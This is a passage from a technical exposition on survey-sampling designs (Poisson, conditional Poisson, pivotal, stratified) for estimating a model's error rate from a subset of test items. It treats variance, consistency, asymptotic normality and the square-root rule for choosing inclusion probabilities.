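No step changes any item's probability on average, so each item enters the sample with exactly its original π_i. In the example, the first two hard items have probability 0.25 each. One of them goes on with 0.5 and the other drops to zero. The remaining item meets the third, and one of the two goes on with 0.75. That one meets the fourth, and because their probabilities sum to 1, exactly one of them enters the sample. The design therefore picks one item at random from every four hard items and, further down the list, one from every sixteen easy ones, independently each time. If the order within each group is random, the standard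 error is 2.7 points, the same as for the stratified design. An evaluator who has a surrogate can reduce it by sorting each group by predicted loss, because neighbours on the list then tend to have similar losses and it matters less which of them enters the sample.

A bad list order raises the variance of pivotal sampling little. Chauvet proved that, for equal probabilities and a pool size N that is a multiple of the sample size n, this variance is at most (N − 1)/(N − n) times that of simple random sampling. For systematic sampling, the worst case is n times that bound. With 100 items out of 1,000, these factors are 1.11 and 111. Chauvet also computed the variances for a made-up population of 12 units with samples of four. When the values rose steadily along the list, the variance was 0.17 times that of simple random sampling for the pivotal design and 0.27 times for the systematic one.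 When the values followed a repeating cycle, the factors were 1.36 and 5.44.

Under pivotal sampling, as under systematic sampling, many pairs of neighbouring items have π_ij = 0, so no unbiased variance estimate exists. Chauvet and Ruiz-Gazen (2016) proved in *A comparison of pivotal sampling and unequal probability sampling with replacement* that pivotal sampling is never less precise than drawing with replacement. The usual variance estimate for draws with replacement can therefore be used instead, since on average it does not understate the variance.

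### The designs on the running example

The table gives standard errors in percentage points. For the first column of results, the evaluator weights the errors, as in all the calculations so far. For the second, the evaluator weights the correct answers to estimate the same model's accuracy, which is 86%. The evaluator scores 100 items under every design, except that Poisson sampling gives 100 on average and drawing with replacement can repeat an item.

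| Design | π, hard | π, easy | Weighting errors | Weighting correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, equal probabilities | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.55 | 8.8 |
| Simple random | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Poisson | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 3.0 | 10.8 |
| With replacement (Hansen-Hurwitz) | 0.25 per 100 draws | 0.0625 per 100 draws | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| Conditional Poisson, large-sample formula | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 2.7 | 6.6 |
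| Stratified, 20 hard and 80 easy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Stratified, 50 hard and 50 easy | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

(For draws with replacement, the π columns show the expected number of times that an item comes up.)

The designs estimate the error rate with similar precision, but the second column shows that they differ in how precisely they estimate accuracy. Under simple random and stratified sampling, the weights add up to exactly 1,000 in every sample, so the estimated error rate and accuracy always add up to 100% and are equally precise. Conditional Poisson sampling fixes the number of items in the sample but not the mix of hard and easy ones, so the total weight varies. For example, the weights add up to 1,060 in a sample with 45 hard items and 55 easy ones. Most of that excess goes into the accuracy estimate, which sums the weights of correctly answered items, because the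 model answers 86% of the pool correctly.

When the π_i take only a few distinct values, as here, stratifying on those values is the better choice. It is easy to carry out and protects the estimate whether the model is usually right or usually wrong. Conditional Poisson and pivotal sampling are more useful when a surrogate gives every item its own probability, leaving no groups of equal π_i to stratify on.

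### The cost of a random sample size

Recent methods that use predictions to choose test items mostly use Poisson sampling, and Skalnes and Oberst measure how much variance this adds. Most of their estimates come from the difference estimator. The variance formulas above apply to it if ℓ_i stands for the loss minus its predicted value, because the average prediction over the pool is a known constant and adds no variance.

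For the same π_i, they show that the large-sample variance of the Poisson estimate exceeds that of the conditional Poisson estimate by

(Σ ℓ_i(1 − π_i))² / (N² Σ π_i(1 − π_i)).

This is the squared covariance between the estimate and the sample size, divided by the variance of the sample size. It is the part of the estimate's variance that a linear dependence on the sample size explains, and it is never negative. In the running example it is 112.5²/(1,000² × 84.375) = 0.00015, a sixth of the Poisson variance. Each item beyond the expected 100 raises the estimated error rate by 0.13 percentage points on average.

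The excess is zero only if Σ ℓ_i(1 − π_i) is zero. With raw losses of 0 and 1, this requires that the model be perfect or that the evaluator be certain to score every item the model fails. With prediction errors, the sum can also be zero because positive and negative terms can cancel. In theory, fixing the sample size should therefore reduce the variance when the predictions are biased or absent, but make almost no difference when they are good.

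Skalnes and Oberst tested this in 14 settings. They compared simple random, Poisson and conditional Poisson sampling at budgets of 100, 300, 500, 700 and 1,000 labels, with 5,000 random seeds for each. Four settings used simulated data. Two used a Pew Research Center survey on approval of Joe Biden and Donald Trump, with a deliberately spoiled predictor. Four estimated average income in a US state with a predictor trained on Californians, and the last four repeated experiments from an earlier paper on active inference, including one on AlphaFold's protein predictions. Conditional Poisson sampling had a significantly smaller root-mean-square error than Poisson sampling in six of the 14 settings. The table shows the results for these six, averaged over the budgets.

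| Setting | Bias of the predictor | Error compared with Poisson | Error compared with simple random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no predictor, true mean 2 | none used | −26% | no significant difference |
| Simulated, biased predictor | predictions 1 too high | −30% | no significant difference |
| Biden approval, spoiled predictor | +35% | −16% | −11% |
| Trump approval, spoiled predictor | +115% | −13% | +86% |
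| Income, Alabama | +29% | −3% | −15% |
| Income, Oregon | +23% | −4% | −15% |

In the other eight settings the two designs did not differ significantly, and conditional Poisson sampling stayed within 4% of Poisson sampling at every budget. The gains in the six settings already appeared with 100 labels, although the theory concerns large samples. The nominal 90% intervals for conditional Poisson sampling contained the true value between 86% and 90% of the time. The 86% came from the AlphaFold data, where the figure for Poisson sampling was 87%.

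The largest gains, 26% and 30%, come from simulations with equal probabilities, where conditional Poisson sampling is the same as simple random sampling. They show how much a random sample size can reduce precision, but an evaluator could avoid most of that loss without changing the design, by dividing by the actual number of sampled items instead of the expected number. The 3% and 4% for income are probably closer to what an evaluator with an ordinary, somewhat biased predictor would gain over Poisson sampling. Even so, a fixed budget is useful in itself, and it did not significantly reduce precision in any of the 14 settings.

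The Trump row shows that bad weights can make the estimate worse than simple random sampling. Skalnes and Oberst biased the predictor by adding 3 to the log-odds of every prediction, so that it put Trump's approval at 65% when the true figure was 30%. They then sampled each respondent in proportion to the smaller of the predicted chances of approving and disapproving, which favours people about whom the predictor is unsure. A respondent with an original prediction of 50% now had one of 95%, and the sampling weight fell from 0.50 to 0.05. If that person disapproved, the prediction error was close to its maximum and the inclusion probability was very small, the same combination that inflates the Poisson formula. With a fixed sample size, the error was 86% larger than that of simple random sampling with the same number of labels, and Poisson sampling did even worse. Fixing the sample size therefore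 helped, but it could not make up for the wrong probabilities. For a badly biased predictor, Skalnes and Oberst recommend simple random sampling or a different predictor for the weights. The second predictor can be cruder than the first, as long as it gives more weight to the items where the first one errs most.

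## When the estimate converges to the full-test-set score

With about 100 items scored, the Horvitz-Thompson estimate in the running example has a standard error of 3 percentage points. An evaluator who scores more items expects the estimate to get closer to L. An estimator is *consistent* if, for any margin, however narrow, the probability that the estimate lies within that margin of L tends to 1 as the sample grows. Whether the Horvitz-Thompson estimator is consistent depends on the sampling design, and "as the sample grows" can mean two different things.

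### A fixed pool and a growing pool

The estimate can converge as the evaluator scores more of a fixed pool. Under Poisson sampling in the running example, the standard error falls from 3.0 points at 100 items to 1.9 at 200 and 1.1 at 400. When all 1,000 items are scored, every π_i is 1 and the estimate equals L.

This kind of convergence is nearly empty. Every design that ends with the whole pool scored converges in this sense, however bad it is at 100 items. A pool of N items also allows only N sample sizes, so there is no limit to take. (Sampling with replacement is an exception, because the evaluator can go on drawing forever. The standard error of the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator is 0.9 points after 1,000 draws and 0.3 after 10,000.)

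The theorems therefore assume that the pool and the sample grow together. Cary Isaki and Wayne Fuller set out the usual framework in 1982: a sequence of finite populations, each containing the one before, with sizes that increase without limit. For example, the pools might have 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 items, with a fifth of the items hard and the same error rates in each pool. If an evaluator scores about a tenth of each pool, the standard errors under Poisson sampling are 3.0, 0.95 and 0.3 points. Only one of these pools exists. The others help us work out what happens when n is large but most of the pool remains unscored.

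L can differ from one pool to the next, so consistency here means that L̂ − L goes to zero, even if L̂ itself does not converge.

### Consistency from a shrinking variance

An unbiased estimator is *mean-square consistent* if its variance goes to zero. Chebyshev's inequality then gives ordinary consistency, since the probability that the estimate differs from L by more than ε is at most Var(L̂)/ε². For the pool of 100,000 items, the probability of an error larger than 2 points is at most (0.3/2)², or 2.25%.

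The remaining step is to bound the variance, which Guillaume Chauvet does in *A note on the consistency of the Narain-Horvitz-Thompson estimator*, starting from the general formula in the previous section. Let π_min be the smallest inclusion probability in the pool, and D the largest value of |π_ij − π_i π_j| over all pairs of different items.

1. In the sum over single items, (1 − π_i)/π_i is at most 1/π_min. After division by N², this sum is at most mean(ℓ_i²)/(N π_min).
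2. In the sum over pairs, each term is at most |ℓ_i ℓ_j| D/π_min². The products |ℓ_i ℓ_j| add up to at most N Σ ℓ_i², so after division by N² this sum is at most mean(ℓ_i²) D/π_min².

Together,

Var(L̂) ≤ [1/(N π_min) + D/π_min²] × mean(ℓ_i²).

Chauvet takes four sufficient conditions from a 2010 paper by Hervé Cardot and colleagues:

- The sampled fraction n/N tends to a limit f with 0 < f < 1.
- Every π_i is at least λ, a positive constant that is the same for all pools in the sequence.
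- The average squared loss, mean(ℓ_i²), never exceeds some constant C.
- Inclusions are only weakly dependent, in the sense that n × D stays bounded.

Under these conditions, the first term in the bracket is at most 1/(λN) and the second is at most a constant divided by λ²n. The variance therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/n and the standard error at least as fast as 1/√n, so quadrupling the sample size halves the bound on the standard error. Statisticians call this *root-n consistency*.

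The bound is loose. For Poisson sampling in the running example, it gives a standard error of 4.7 points, while the true value is 3.0. It is useful for establishing the rate of convergence.

Losses of 0 and 1 always satisfy the condition on mean(ℓ_i²), with C = 1, but costs and response times may not. If one runaway answer accounts for a tenth of the total cost in every pool, however large, the estimate depends on whether that item is in the sample, and a larger pool does not help.

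The proof also treats each ℓ_i as a fixed number. This fails if a human grader marks an answer more harshly after reading several good ones, because an item's loss then depends on which other items are in the sample. For such cases, Aronow, Jang and Offer-Westort (2025), in *On the Foundations of the Design-Based Approach*, define each item's target as its average outcome over the samples that include it. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator is unbiased for the pool average of these targets. But the targets depend on the design, so two evaluators with different designs can get estimates that converge to different scores for the same model.

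### Two substitutes for weak dependence

The condition on n × D is easy to check for simple random sampling, where n × D tends to f²(1 − f), or 0.009 when the evaluator scores a tenth of the pool. Under Poisson sampling, D is zero. The condition is hard to prove for many other designs with unequal probabilities, and it fails for pivotal sampling, where many neighbouring items have π_ij = 0. For two such hard items in the running example, |π_ij − π_i π_j| is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 at every pool size, so n × D grows without limit.

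But those zeros are harmless when losses are never negative, because a negative covariance can only lower the variance. Chauvet's first substitute uses this. It requires only that, for some constant a ≥ 0,

π_ij ≤ (1 + a/n) π_i π_j for every pair.

The term D/π_min² in the bound then becomes a/n. The designs from the previous section with π_ij ≤ π_i π_j all qualify, with a = 0.

His other substitute condition also covers values of either sign, such as prediction errors. It requires the design's variance to be no greater than that of the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator under sampling with replacement, with the same expected count for each item. The whole bracket then shrinks to 1/(N π_min). Poisson sampling can fail this condition because its sample size is random. It does fail in the running example, where its standard error is 3.0 points against 2.9 for the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator, but the failure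 doesn't matter because D is zero.

| Design | n × D stays bounded | π_ij ≤ (1 + a/n) π_i π_j | Never less precise than with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | yes | yes | yes |
| Stratified, a few large groups | yes | yes | yes |
| Poisson | yes | yes | no |
| Conditional Poisson | yes | yes | yes |
| Pivotal | no | yes | yes |
| Systematic, fixed list order | no | no | no |
| Whole documents of ten questions | no | no | no |

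If the other three conditions hold and losses are never negative, one "yes" in a row of the table is enough for the estimate to converge to the full-test-set score. If the values can be positive or negative, a "yes" in the middle column does not count.

All these tests use only π_i and π_ij. *On the convergence of the Horvitz-Thompson estimator* (Robinson, 1982) had already given conditions and rates of convergence in those terms.

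### Designs that fail the tests and still converge

The last row of the table is too pessimistic. In the previous section, drawing 10 of 100 documents with ten questions each gave a standard error of 10.5 points. Drawing 1,000 of 10,000 documents gives 1.0. The design fails every test in the table because two questions on the same document always have π_ij = 0.1, but the error still shrinks because each question shares its document with only nine others, however large the pool becomes.

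A condition on all the covariances together catches this. Let V be the N × N matrix with entries Cov(R_i/π_i, R_j/π_j), and v_max its largest eigenvalue, which is the most that V can stretch any vector. The general variance formula is (1/N²) Σ_i Σ_j ℓ_i ℓ_j V_ij, so

Var(L̂) ≤ (v_max/N) × mean(ℓ_i²).

The estimate converges if v_max/N goes to zero and the average squared loss stays bounded. *Simple Standard Errors for Complicated (Quasi-)Experimental Designs* (Klosin and Roth, 2026) uses a condition of this kind, with arguments similar to those Angèle Delevoye and Fredrik Sävje gave in 2020 for the consistency of the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. For the documents, v_max is about 90 at every pool size, so v_max/N goes to zero as the pool grows. If the pool grew by adding questions to the same 100 documents, v_max would grow in proportion to N and the estimate might not converge. *Consistency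 of estimators and variance estimators for two-stage sampling* (Chauvet and Vallée, 2018) proves consistency for a general class of designs that sample documents and then questions within them.

The constant floor under the inclusion probabilities is also stricter than necessary, because a few very large weights are acceptable if the rest are moderate. The idea is easiest to see with Poisson sampling and losses between 0 and 1, where

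Var(L̂) ≤ mean(1/π_i)/N.

The average weight over the pool may grow, as long as it grows more slowly than N. In the running example it is 13.6.

### When the sampled fraction shrinks to zero

An evaluator who scores 1,000 conversations out of a million logged ones is not sampling a constant share of the pool. If n/N goes to zero, the average inclusion probability does too, and no constant floor λ can hold. A floor that falls along with n/N is enough. Suppose that under Poisson sampling every item has

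π_i ≥ c × n/N

for some constant c > 0. Then 1/π_i is at most N/(cn), and

Var(L̂) = (1/N²) Σ ℓ_i² (1 − π_i)/π_i ≤ (1/N²) × N/(cn) × Σ ℓ_i² = mean(ℓ_i²)/(cn).

N no longer appears in the expression, so the variance goes to zero whenever n grows without limit and the average squared loss stays bounded, even if the pool grows much faster than the sample. In the running example, c is 0.0625/0.1 = 0.625.

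With the same mix of items and the same relative probabilities, scoring about 1,000 items gives a standard error of 0.95 points for a pool of 10,000 and 1.02 points for a pool of one million or ten million. What counts is the number of items scored, and the share of the pool hardly matters. (Meng's result for a plain average with a fixed selection correlation was the opposite, with an error that grows with the size of the population.)

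The argument carries over to designs that meet either of Chauvet's substitutes, because 1/(N π_min) is at most 1/(cn) for them too.

### Unbiased estimates that never converge

Suppose an evaluator splits the pool into two halves and flips one coin to choose which half to score. Every item has π = 0.5, so positivity holds and the estimate is unbiased. If one half of the running example contains the 200 hard items and 300 easy ones, its error rate is 115/500, or 23%, and the other half's is 25/500, or 5%. The estimate is always one of these two numbers, 9 percentage points from the true 14%. With a pool of a million items split the same way, it is still 9 points off, even though the evaluator scores half a million items. The error doesn't shrink because the design has only one random event, and v_max/N equals 1 at every pool size.

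Systematic sampling can fail in the same way. In the earlier example with 16 rotating templates, the easy items alone gave a standard error of 15.5 points, and that figure stays the same if the list is longer but keeps the same rotation.

Very small inclusion probabilities cause a different, less noticeable failure. Suppose a surrogate is confident that the model gets certain items right, and the evaluator gives each of them π = 3/N, while the hard items keep π = 0.25. The surrogate is wrong about 4% of the pool, the easy errors of the running example. On average, the sample contains 0.04N × 3/N = 0.12 of these errors, regardless of pool size. Each one that appears adds (1/N) × N/3, or 33 points, to the estimate.

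As the pool grows, the hard items' contribution to the estimate varies less and less around 10%. About 89% of samples contain no easy error, and their estimates settle at 10%. About 11% contain one, which raises the estimate to 43%. The average is still 14%, and the standard error stays near 11.5 points. An evaluator drawing larger and larger samples would most likely see a stable 10% and mistake it for convergence. Positivity is therefore not enough for consistency, since every π_i is above zero in every pool. The inclusion probabilities also need a floor proportional to n/N, at least for items the model might get wrong.

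The last failure comes from standard software. Chauvet (2021), in *A cautionary note on the Hanurav-Vijayan sampling algorithm*, examines a fixed-size design that respects the requested probabilities exactly, gives every pair of items a positive π_ij, and is the default for unequal-probability sampling in the SURVEYSELECT procedure of SAS, a statistics package. It works in two phases:

1. The program sorts the items by π_i and looks at the n largest probabilities. If they are not all equal, it picks a random number n′ between 1 and n. The n − n′ items with the largest probabilities go straight into the sample, and the program adjusts the probabilities of all the other items so that they add up to n′.
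2. It draws n′ of the other items, using the adjusted probabilities.

Averaged over phase 1, the adjusted probabilities equal the original ones, so the estimate is unbiased. But phase 1 is a single random event that affects every item in the pool at once, like the coin flip.

Suppose a sample of 100 is drawn from 1,000 items, of which 50 have π = 0.4, 50 have π = 0.2, and the other 900 have π = 70/900 ≈ 0.078. The model errs on half of the 100 items with higher π and a tenth of the 900, so it again makes 140 errors, for an accuracy of 86%. By Chauvet's formulas, phase 1 has two possible outcomes. With probability 0.23, the 50 items with π = 0.4 all enter the sample, and the probabilities of the 900 are multiplied by 0.625. With probability 0.77, no item enters automatically, and the probabilities of the 900 are multiplied by 1.11. In both cases the Horvitz-Thompson estimator divides by the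 original probabilities. If the evaluator weights the correct answers, the estimated accuracy centres on 58% in the first case and 94% in the second. Enlarging the pool and the sample a thousandfold removes the scatter around these two values but does not bring them closer together.

If the evaluator weights the errors instead, the two centres are 13.4% and 14.2%. The design would look fine in that test.

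Chauvet proves that the estimator is consistent if the gaps between neighbouring values among the n largest probabilities shrink faster than 1/N. If the gaps are λ/N with λ constant, the estimator is inconsistent for some outcomes. He also simulated two artificial populations of 2,000 to 20,000 units with four outcome variables, drawing 10,000 samples of 20% of the units in each setting. The variance rose in 17 of 72 comparisons between one size and the next, though it should fall as the size grows. For one variable, the variance with 4,000 sampled units was 81% of the variance with 400, when it should have been about a tenth.

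Dividing by the adjusted probabilities from phase 1 mostly fixed this in the simulations, but it was less precise for outcomes that rose linearly with the inclusion probability. Chauvet advises avoiding the design and using Sampford's or Chromy's method, which the same SAS procedure also offers. The running example would be safe because its 100 largest probabilities are all 0.25, so phase 1 makes no adjustment. The problem arises when a surrogate gives each item its own probability.

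### What asymptotic normality adds

Consistency means only that L̂ converges to L. An estimator is also *asymptotically normal* if the ratio of L̂ − L to its standard error approaches a standard normal distribution. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that at most 25% of estimates lie more than two standard errors from L. For a normal distribution the figure is about 5%, which is why the usual 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors in each direction.

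Skalnes and Oberst prove asymptotic normality for Poisson and conditional Poisson sampling. They assume that the sampled fraction tends to a limit between 0 and 1 and that all inclusion probabilities lie between γ and 1 − γ for some fixed γ > 0. They also assume that the average fourth power of the losses stays bounded and that N times the variance stays bounded away from zero. For Poisson sampling, the estimate is a sum of independent terms, so a standard central limit theorem applies once no single item accounts for a noticeable share of the variance.

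Under conditional Poisson sampling the terms are dependent, so Skalnes and Oberst rely on Hájek's 1964 theorem. It requires that

Σ π_i(1 − π_i) → ∞.

This sum is the variance of the sample size under Poisson sampling, 84.4 in the running example. Each term is at most π_i and at most 1 − π_i, so the sum can grow without limit only if the numbers of scored and unscored items both do. The condition concerns only the design and is not enough to make the estimate converge. It holds in the example with π = 3/N, where the hard items alone make the sum grow.

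Pivotal sampling needs a different proof, which Chauvet (2015) gives in *Martingale central-limit theorems for pivotal sampling*. He writes the error as a sum of n uncorrelated terms, one for each stretch of the list over which the probabilities add up to 1. For other fixed-size designs, *Complex Sampling Designs* (Han and Wellner, 2019) cites Yves Berger's result that a design has a normal limit if the Kullback-Leibler divergence between its distribution over samples and that of conditional Poisson sampling with the same π_i gets small enough.

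An estimate can be consistent without being asymptotically normal. Suppose a model gets only ten items wrong in every pool, however large, and each of those items has π = 0.1. As the pool grows, L and the error of the estimate both go to zero. But at every pool size, 35% of samples contain none of the ten wrong items, so the distribution of the estimate never becomes normal. N times the variance must stay away from zero to rule out such cases, and very accurate models come close to violating this condition.

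In the running example, with 100 items, the estimate is only roughly normally distributed. Its skewness, which is zero for a normal distribution, is 0.33 under Poisson sampling because the few errors on easy items have weights of 16. With a pool and sample a hundred times larger, the skewness is 0.03. Chauvet and Gerber derive upper bounds on the probability of a large error that hold at a given pool size, not just in the limit, which makes them useful for small samples.

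### Distance from the population score

All of this concerns L, the score on the pool. For the population score μ, the error has two parts:

L̂ − μ = (L̂ − L) + (L − μ).

The first is the sampling error within the pool and the second is the pool's own error. If the pool is a random draw from the population, the two parts are uncorrelated, because the sampling error averages zero for every possible pool. Their variances therefore add:

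Var(L̂ − μ) = average Var(L̂) within a pool + σ²/N,

where σ² is the variance of the loss in the population. Skalnes and Oberst obtain the same split for a much wider class of estimates. Multiplied by n, the pool's term becomes (n/N)σ², so it is small when the evaluator scores a small fraction of the pool and grows in importance with that fraction.

The table shows the running example under Poisson sampling, in percentage points, with L(1 − L) in place of σ².

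| Items scored | Sampling error within the pool | Pool's own error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.00 | 1.10 | 3.19 |
| 200 | 1.95 | 1.10 | 2.24 |
| 400 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.55 |
| 600 | 0.63 | 1.10 | 1.27 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Scoring more of the pool reduces only the errors in the first column. Grading all 1,000 items instead of 400 costs 2.5 times as much and lowers the total error by less than half a point.

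A larger pool does not help much either if the number of scored items stays the same. Under simple random sampling the two variances add up to exactly σ²/n, whatever N is, so the unscored items add no information about the population. For 100 scored items, the total is 3.47 points. Unscored items help only when the evaluator knows something about them in advance, such as which ones are hard, and uses it in the design. The uneven design does this, which brings the total down to 3.19 points.

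## Choosing the sampling probabilities

Before scoring an item, an evaluator usually has only a guess at how likely the model is to fail it. The running example has so far used π = 0.25 for hard items and 0.0625 for easy ones without justification. A short calculation gives the best probabilities for a given set of guesses.

### The square-root rule

Before scoring, the evaluator does not know ℓ_i but can treat it as random, with expected square a_i = E[ℓ_i²]. Averaged over the possible losses, the Poisson variance is

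(1/N²) Σ a_i (1/π_i − 1).

Only Σ a_i/π_i depends on the design. The evaluator minimises it while keeping the expected sample size Σ π_i equal to n:

1. Add the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as a price per expected item: Σ a_i/π_i + λ(Σ π_i − n).
2. Set the derivative with respect to each π_i to zero: −a_i/π_i² + λ = 0, so π_i = √(a_i/λ).
3. Choose λ so that the probabilities add up to n: π_i = n √a_i / Σ_j √a_j.

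An item's best inclusion probability is therefore proportional to the square root of its expected squared loss. This choice gives a minimum because each a_i/π_i is convex in π_i.

Here p_i is the probability that the model gets item i wrong (earlier, it was the probability of a draw). A loss of 0 or 1 equals its own square, so a_i = p_i and the rule is π_i ∝ √p_i. In the running example, p_i is 0.5 for hard items and 0.05 for easy ones. The model is ten times as likely to get a hard item wrong, but a hard item's sampling probability should be only √10 ≈ 3.2 times as high. With a budget of 100 items, that gives π = 0.221 for hard items and 0.070 for easy ones. The standard error is 2.98 points, compared with 3.55 for Poisson sampling with equal probabilities, so the 100 items give about the same precision as 136 uniformly sampled ones. The design used so far has a standard error of 3.00 points,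 so the exact ratio matters little near the optimum.

If item i costs c_i to label and the budget is a sum of money, the same calculation gives π_i ∝ √(a_i/c_i). For the same a_i, an item that costs four times as much gets half the probability.

With a large budget, the formula can return a probability above 1. The evaluator then scores those items with certainty, applies the formula to the other items with the remaining budget, and repeats this if any probability still exceeds 1. With a budget of 500 items, the formula gives each hard item a probability of 1.10. Scoring all 200 hard items leaves 300 labels for the 800 easy ones, so π is 0.375 for each easy item and the standard error is 0.8 points. An item with π = 1 adds nothing to the variance, so it also makes sense to always score items whose losses could be very large, such as an answer that might account for a tenth of the total computing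 cost.

### Rules for other designs and estimators

In stratified sampling, the evaluator chooses how many items n_h to score in each group. The same Lagrange calculation gives *Neyman allocation*, n_h ∝ N_h S_h, where S_h is the standard deviation of the losses in group h. In the running example, S_h is 0.50 for hard items and 0.22 for easy ones, so the allocation is 36 hard and 64 easy items. The standard error is then 2.6 points, compared with 2.7 when the evaluator scores 50 of each.

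For losses of 0 and 1, a group with error rate p has a standard deviation S_h of about √(p(1 − p)). Neyman allocation sets sampling rates in proportion to S_h and the square-root rule sets them in proportion to √p, so the two nearly agree when errors are rare. They differ most on a group that the model always fails. The square-root rule samples that group most heavily, because under Poisson sampling the number of errors drawn from it varies. Neyman allocation gives it almost no items, because two or three are enough to measure a group with no variation.

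Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues (2010), in *Active Risk Estimation*, derived a similar rule for draws with replacement and an estimator that divides by the sum of the weights. For that estimator, what matters is how far each loss lies from the overall average R, so the best probability per draw is proportional to √E[(ℓ_i − R)²]. For losses of 0 and 1 this becomes

√((1 − 2R) p_i + R²).

R and p_i are unknown, so Sawade and colleagues estimate both from the model's predicted probabilities. With R = 0.14, the rule draws a hard item 2.6 times as often as an easy one. With R = 0.5, it samples uniformly, and above 0.5 it favours items the model probably gets right.

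In one experiment on error rates, they trained a spam filter on older emails and evaluated it on newer ones, where its true error rate was 2.45%. With 70 labels chosen by the rule, the estimate's average error was about the same as with 200 labels drawn uniformly. The rule did worse than uniform sampling when the classifier was naive Bayes, a simple method that tends to give extreme probabilities. That classifier made some mistakes with near-total confidence, and the rule rarely selected them.

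### Sampling in proportion to the expected loss

If the evaluator knew every loss, the square-root rule would reduce to sampling in proportion to the loss itself. With a fixed number of draws with replacement, no variance would remain. Drawing item i with probability ℓ_i/Σℓ_j and dividing its loss by that probability gives Σℓ_j every time, so a single draw would give L exactly. (Under Poisson sampling, the random sample size would still leave 0.75 points in the running example.)

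Kossen and colleagues start from this ideal case and replace the unknown loss with the surrogate's expected loss. For accuracy, this means π_i ∝ p_i. That choice gains nothing, even when every p_i is correct. With π_i = n p_i/Σp_j,

Σ p_i/π_i = Σ p_i × Σp_j/(n p_i) = (N/n) Σp_j,

and uniform sampling, with π_i = n/N, gives the same sum. In the running example, π is 0.357 for hard items and 0.036 for easy ones. The hard items' share of the variance sum falls from 900 to 180, but the easy items' share rises from 360 to 1,080, so the standard error stays at 3.55 points. A few easy errors, each with a weight of 28, cancel the whole gain.

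More generally, π_i ∝ p_i^s gives the same variance as π_i ∝ p_i^(1−s), as long as no probability exceeds 1. For example, s = 0 and s = 1 give the same variance. The variance is lowest at s = 1/2.

The proportional rule works better for some other losses. If the loss is a squared error and the errors are normally distributed around zero with variance σ_i², the expected loss is σ_i² and the expected squared loss is 3σ_i⁴. The square root of 3σ_i⁴ is proportional to σ_i², so the two rules give the same probabilities. The proportional rule does worse with *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. If a question has two possible answers, and the model and the surrogate are both 99% sure of the same one, the expected loss is 0.056 but the root of the expected square is 0.46. If both are at 50%, both figures are 0.69. The proportional rule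 therefore samples the uncertain question 12 times as often as the confident one, while the best ratio is 1.5.

Kossen and colleagues measured most of their gains on squared error and cross-entropy. In their largest experiments, they evaluated image classifiers by cross-entropy on pools of 1,000 images, using a group of separately trained networks as the surrogate. Their method needed about a quarter as many labels as uniform sampling on the simpler datasets and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They also reported one curve for accuracy, on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10, and the savings were similar.

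One likely reason the proportional rule saves labels on accuracy is a floor in their code, which never lets an item's probability fall below 0.2 times the uniform one. Suppose the model in the running example failed only 0.2% of the easy items, which is closer to how a good image classifier performs. Uniform sampling and the pure proportional rule would both give a standard error of 3.0 points. With the floor, the easy items would get π = 0.02 instead of 0.002, and the standard error would fall to 1.47 points, close to the square-root rule's 1.46. The floor changes nothing in the running example, because the proportional rule already gives easy items more than 0.02.

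Reported gains also depend on the error measure. Kossen and colleagues mainly report the median squared error over many runs, which can hide rare large misses. In the earlier example where some errors had π = 3/N, a typical estimate was 4 points off, while the standard error was 11.5. Averages over runs can also mislead. *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators* (Zhu, Wu and Xu, 2026) estimated the accuracy of a text classifier whose true accuracy was 69.5%. Between 60 and 100 labels, the average active-testing estimate drifted above the true value, but the root-mean-square error barely changed. Rarely sampled errors could produce this pattern over a limited number of runs, although a biased estimator would too.

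### The cost of a wrong guess

A surrogate that misjudges which items are hard can make the estimate much noisier. Suppose the surrogate mistakes the hard items for easy ones, so the evaluator samples the hard items with π = 0.03 and the easy items with π = 0.1175. The sample still has 100 items on average, but each error on a hard item now has a weight of 33. The standard error rises to 5.9 points, about the same as for a uniform sample of 38 items.

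A perfect guess lowers the standard error by only 0.6 points compared with uniform sampling, while this wrong one raises it by 2.4. Real surrogates can do similar damage. In the Trump approval survey above, a biased predictor made the error 86% larger than it would be with simple random sampling.

The simplest protection is to mix in some uniform sampling:

π_i = (1 − ρ) × (surrogate's π_i) + ρ × n/N, with ρ between 0 and 1.

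No probability can then fall below ρn/N, so Σ a_i/π_i is at most 1/ρ times its value under uniform sampling, however bad the surrogate is. Alternatively, the evaluator can raise only the smallest probabilities to a floor and scale down the others to keep the same budget. The table shows standard errors, in points, for the running example. The second column starts from the square-root rule and the third from the wrong guess.

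| Design | Right guess | Wrong guess |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's probabilities unchanged | 2.98 | 5.9 |
| Floor at half the uniform probability | 2.98 | 4.7 |
| Half surrogate, half uniform | 3.09 | 4.2 |
| Uniform | 3.55 | 3.55 |

The half-and-half mixture is 0.1 points worse when the guess is right and 1.7 points better when it is wrong, which makes it a good choice for an untested surrogate. The floor has no effect when the guess is right, because it never applies, but it protects less than the mixture when the guess is wrong. The lower floor in Kossen and colleagues' code, 0.2 times uniform, would not have helped here, because the sampling probability of 0.03 is already above that floor of 0.02.

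An evaluator can also estimate how much mixing is needed. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, do this for an estimator that subtracts a prediction from each label, so the prediction error takes the place of the loss. The method has three steps:

1. Label a small initial batch, and use it to fit a model of the squared prediction error on each item.
2. For each ρ on a grid, calculate the variance that this model implies, assuming that its estimates are wrong in the most damaging way within a set limit. Choose the ρ with the smallest result.
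3. Sample the remaining items with that ρ.

Cross-validation on the labelled data sets the limit in step 2. If the error model is poor, the limit is large and ρ moves towards 1 (uniform sampling). Li and colleagues prove that, if the evaluator can estimate the best ρ consistently, the variance in large samples is no higher than under either uniform sampling or the original probabilities.

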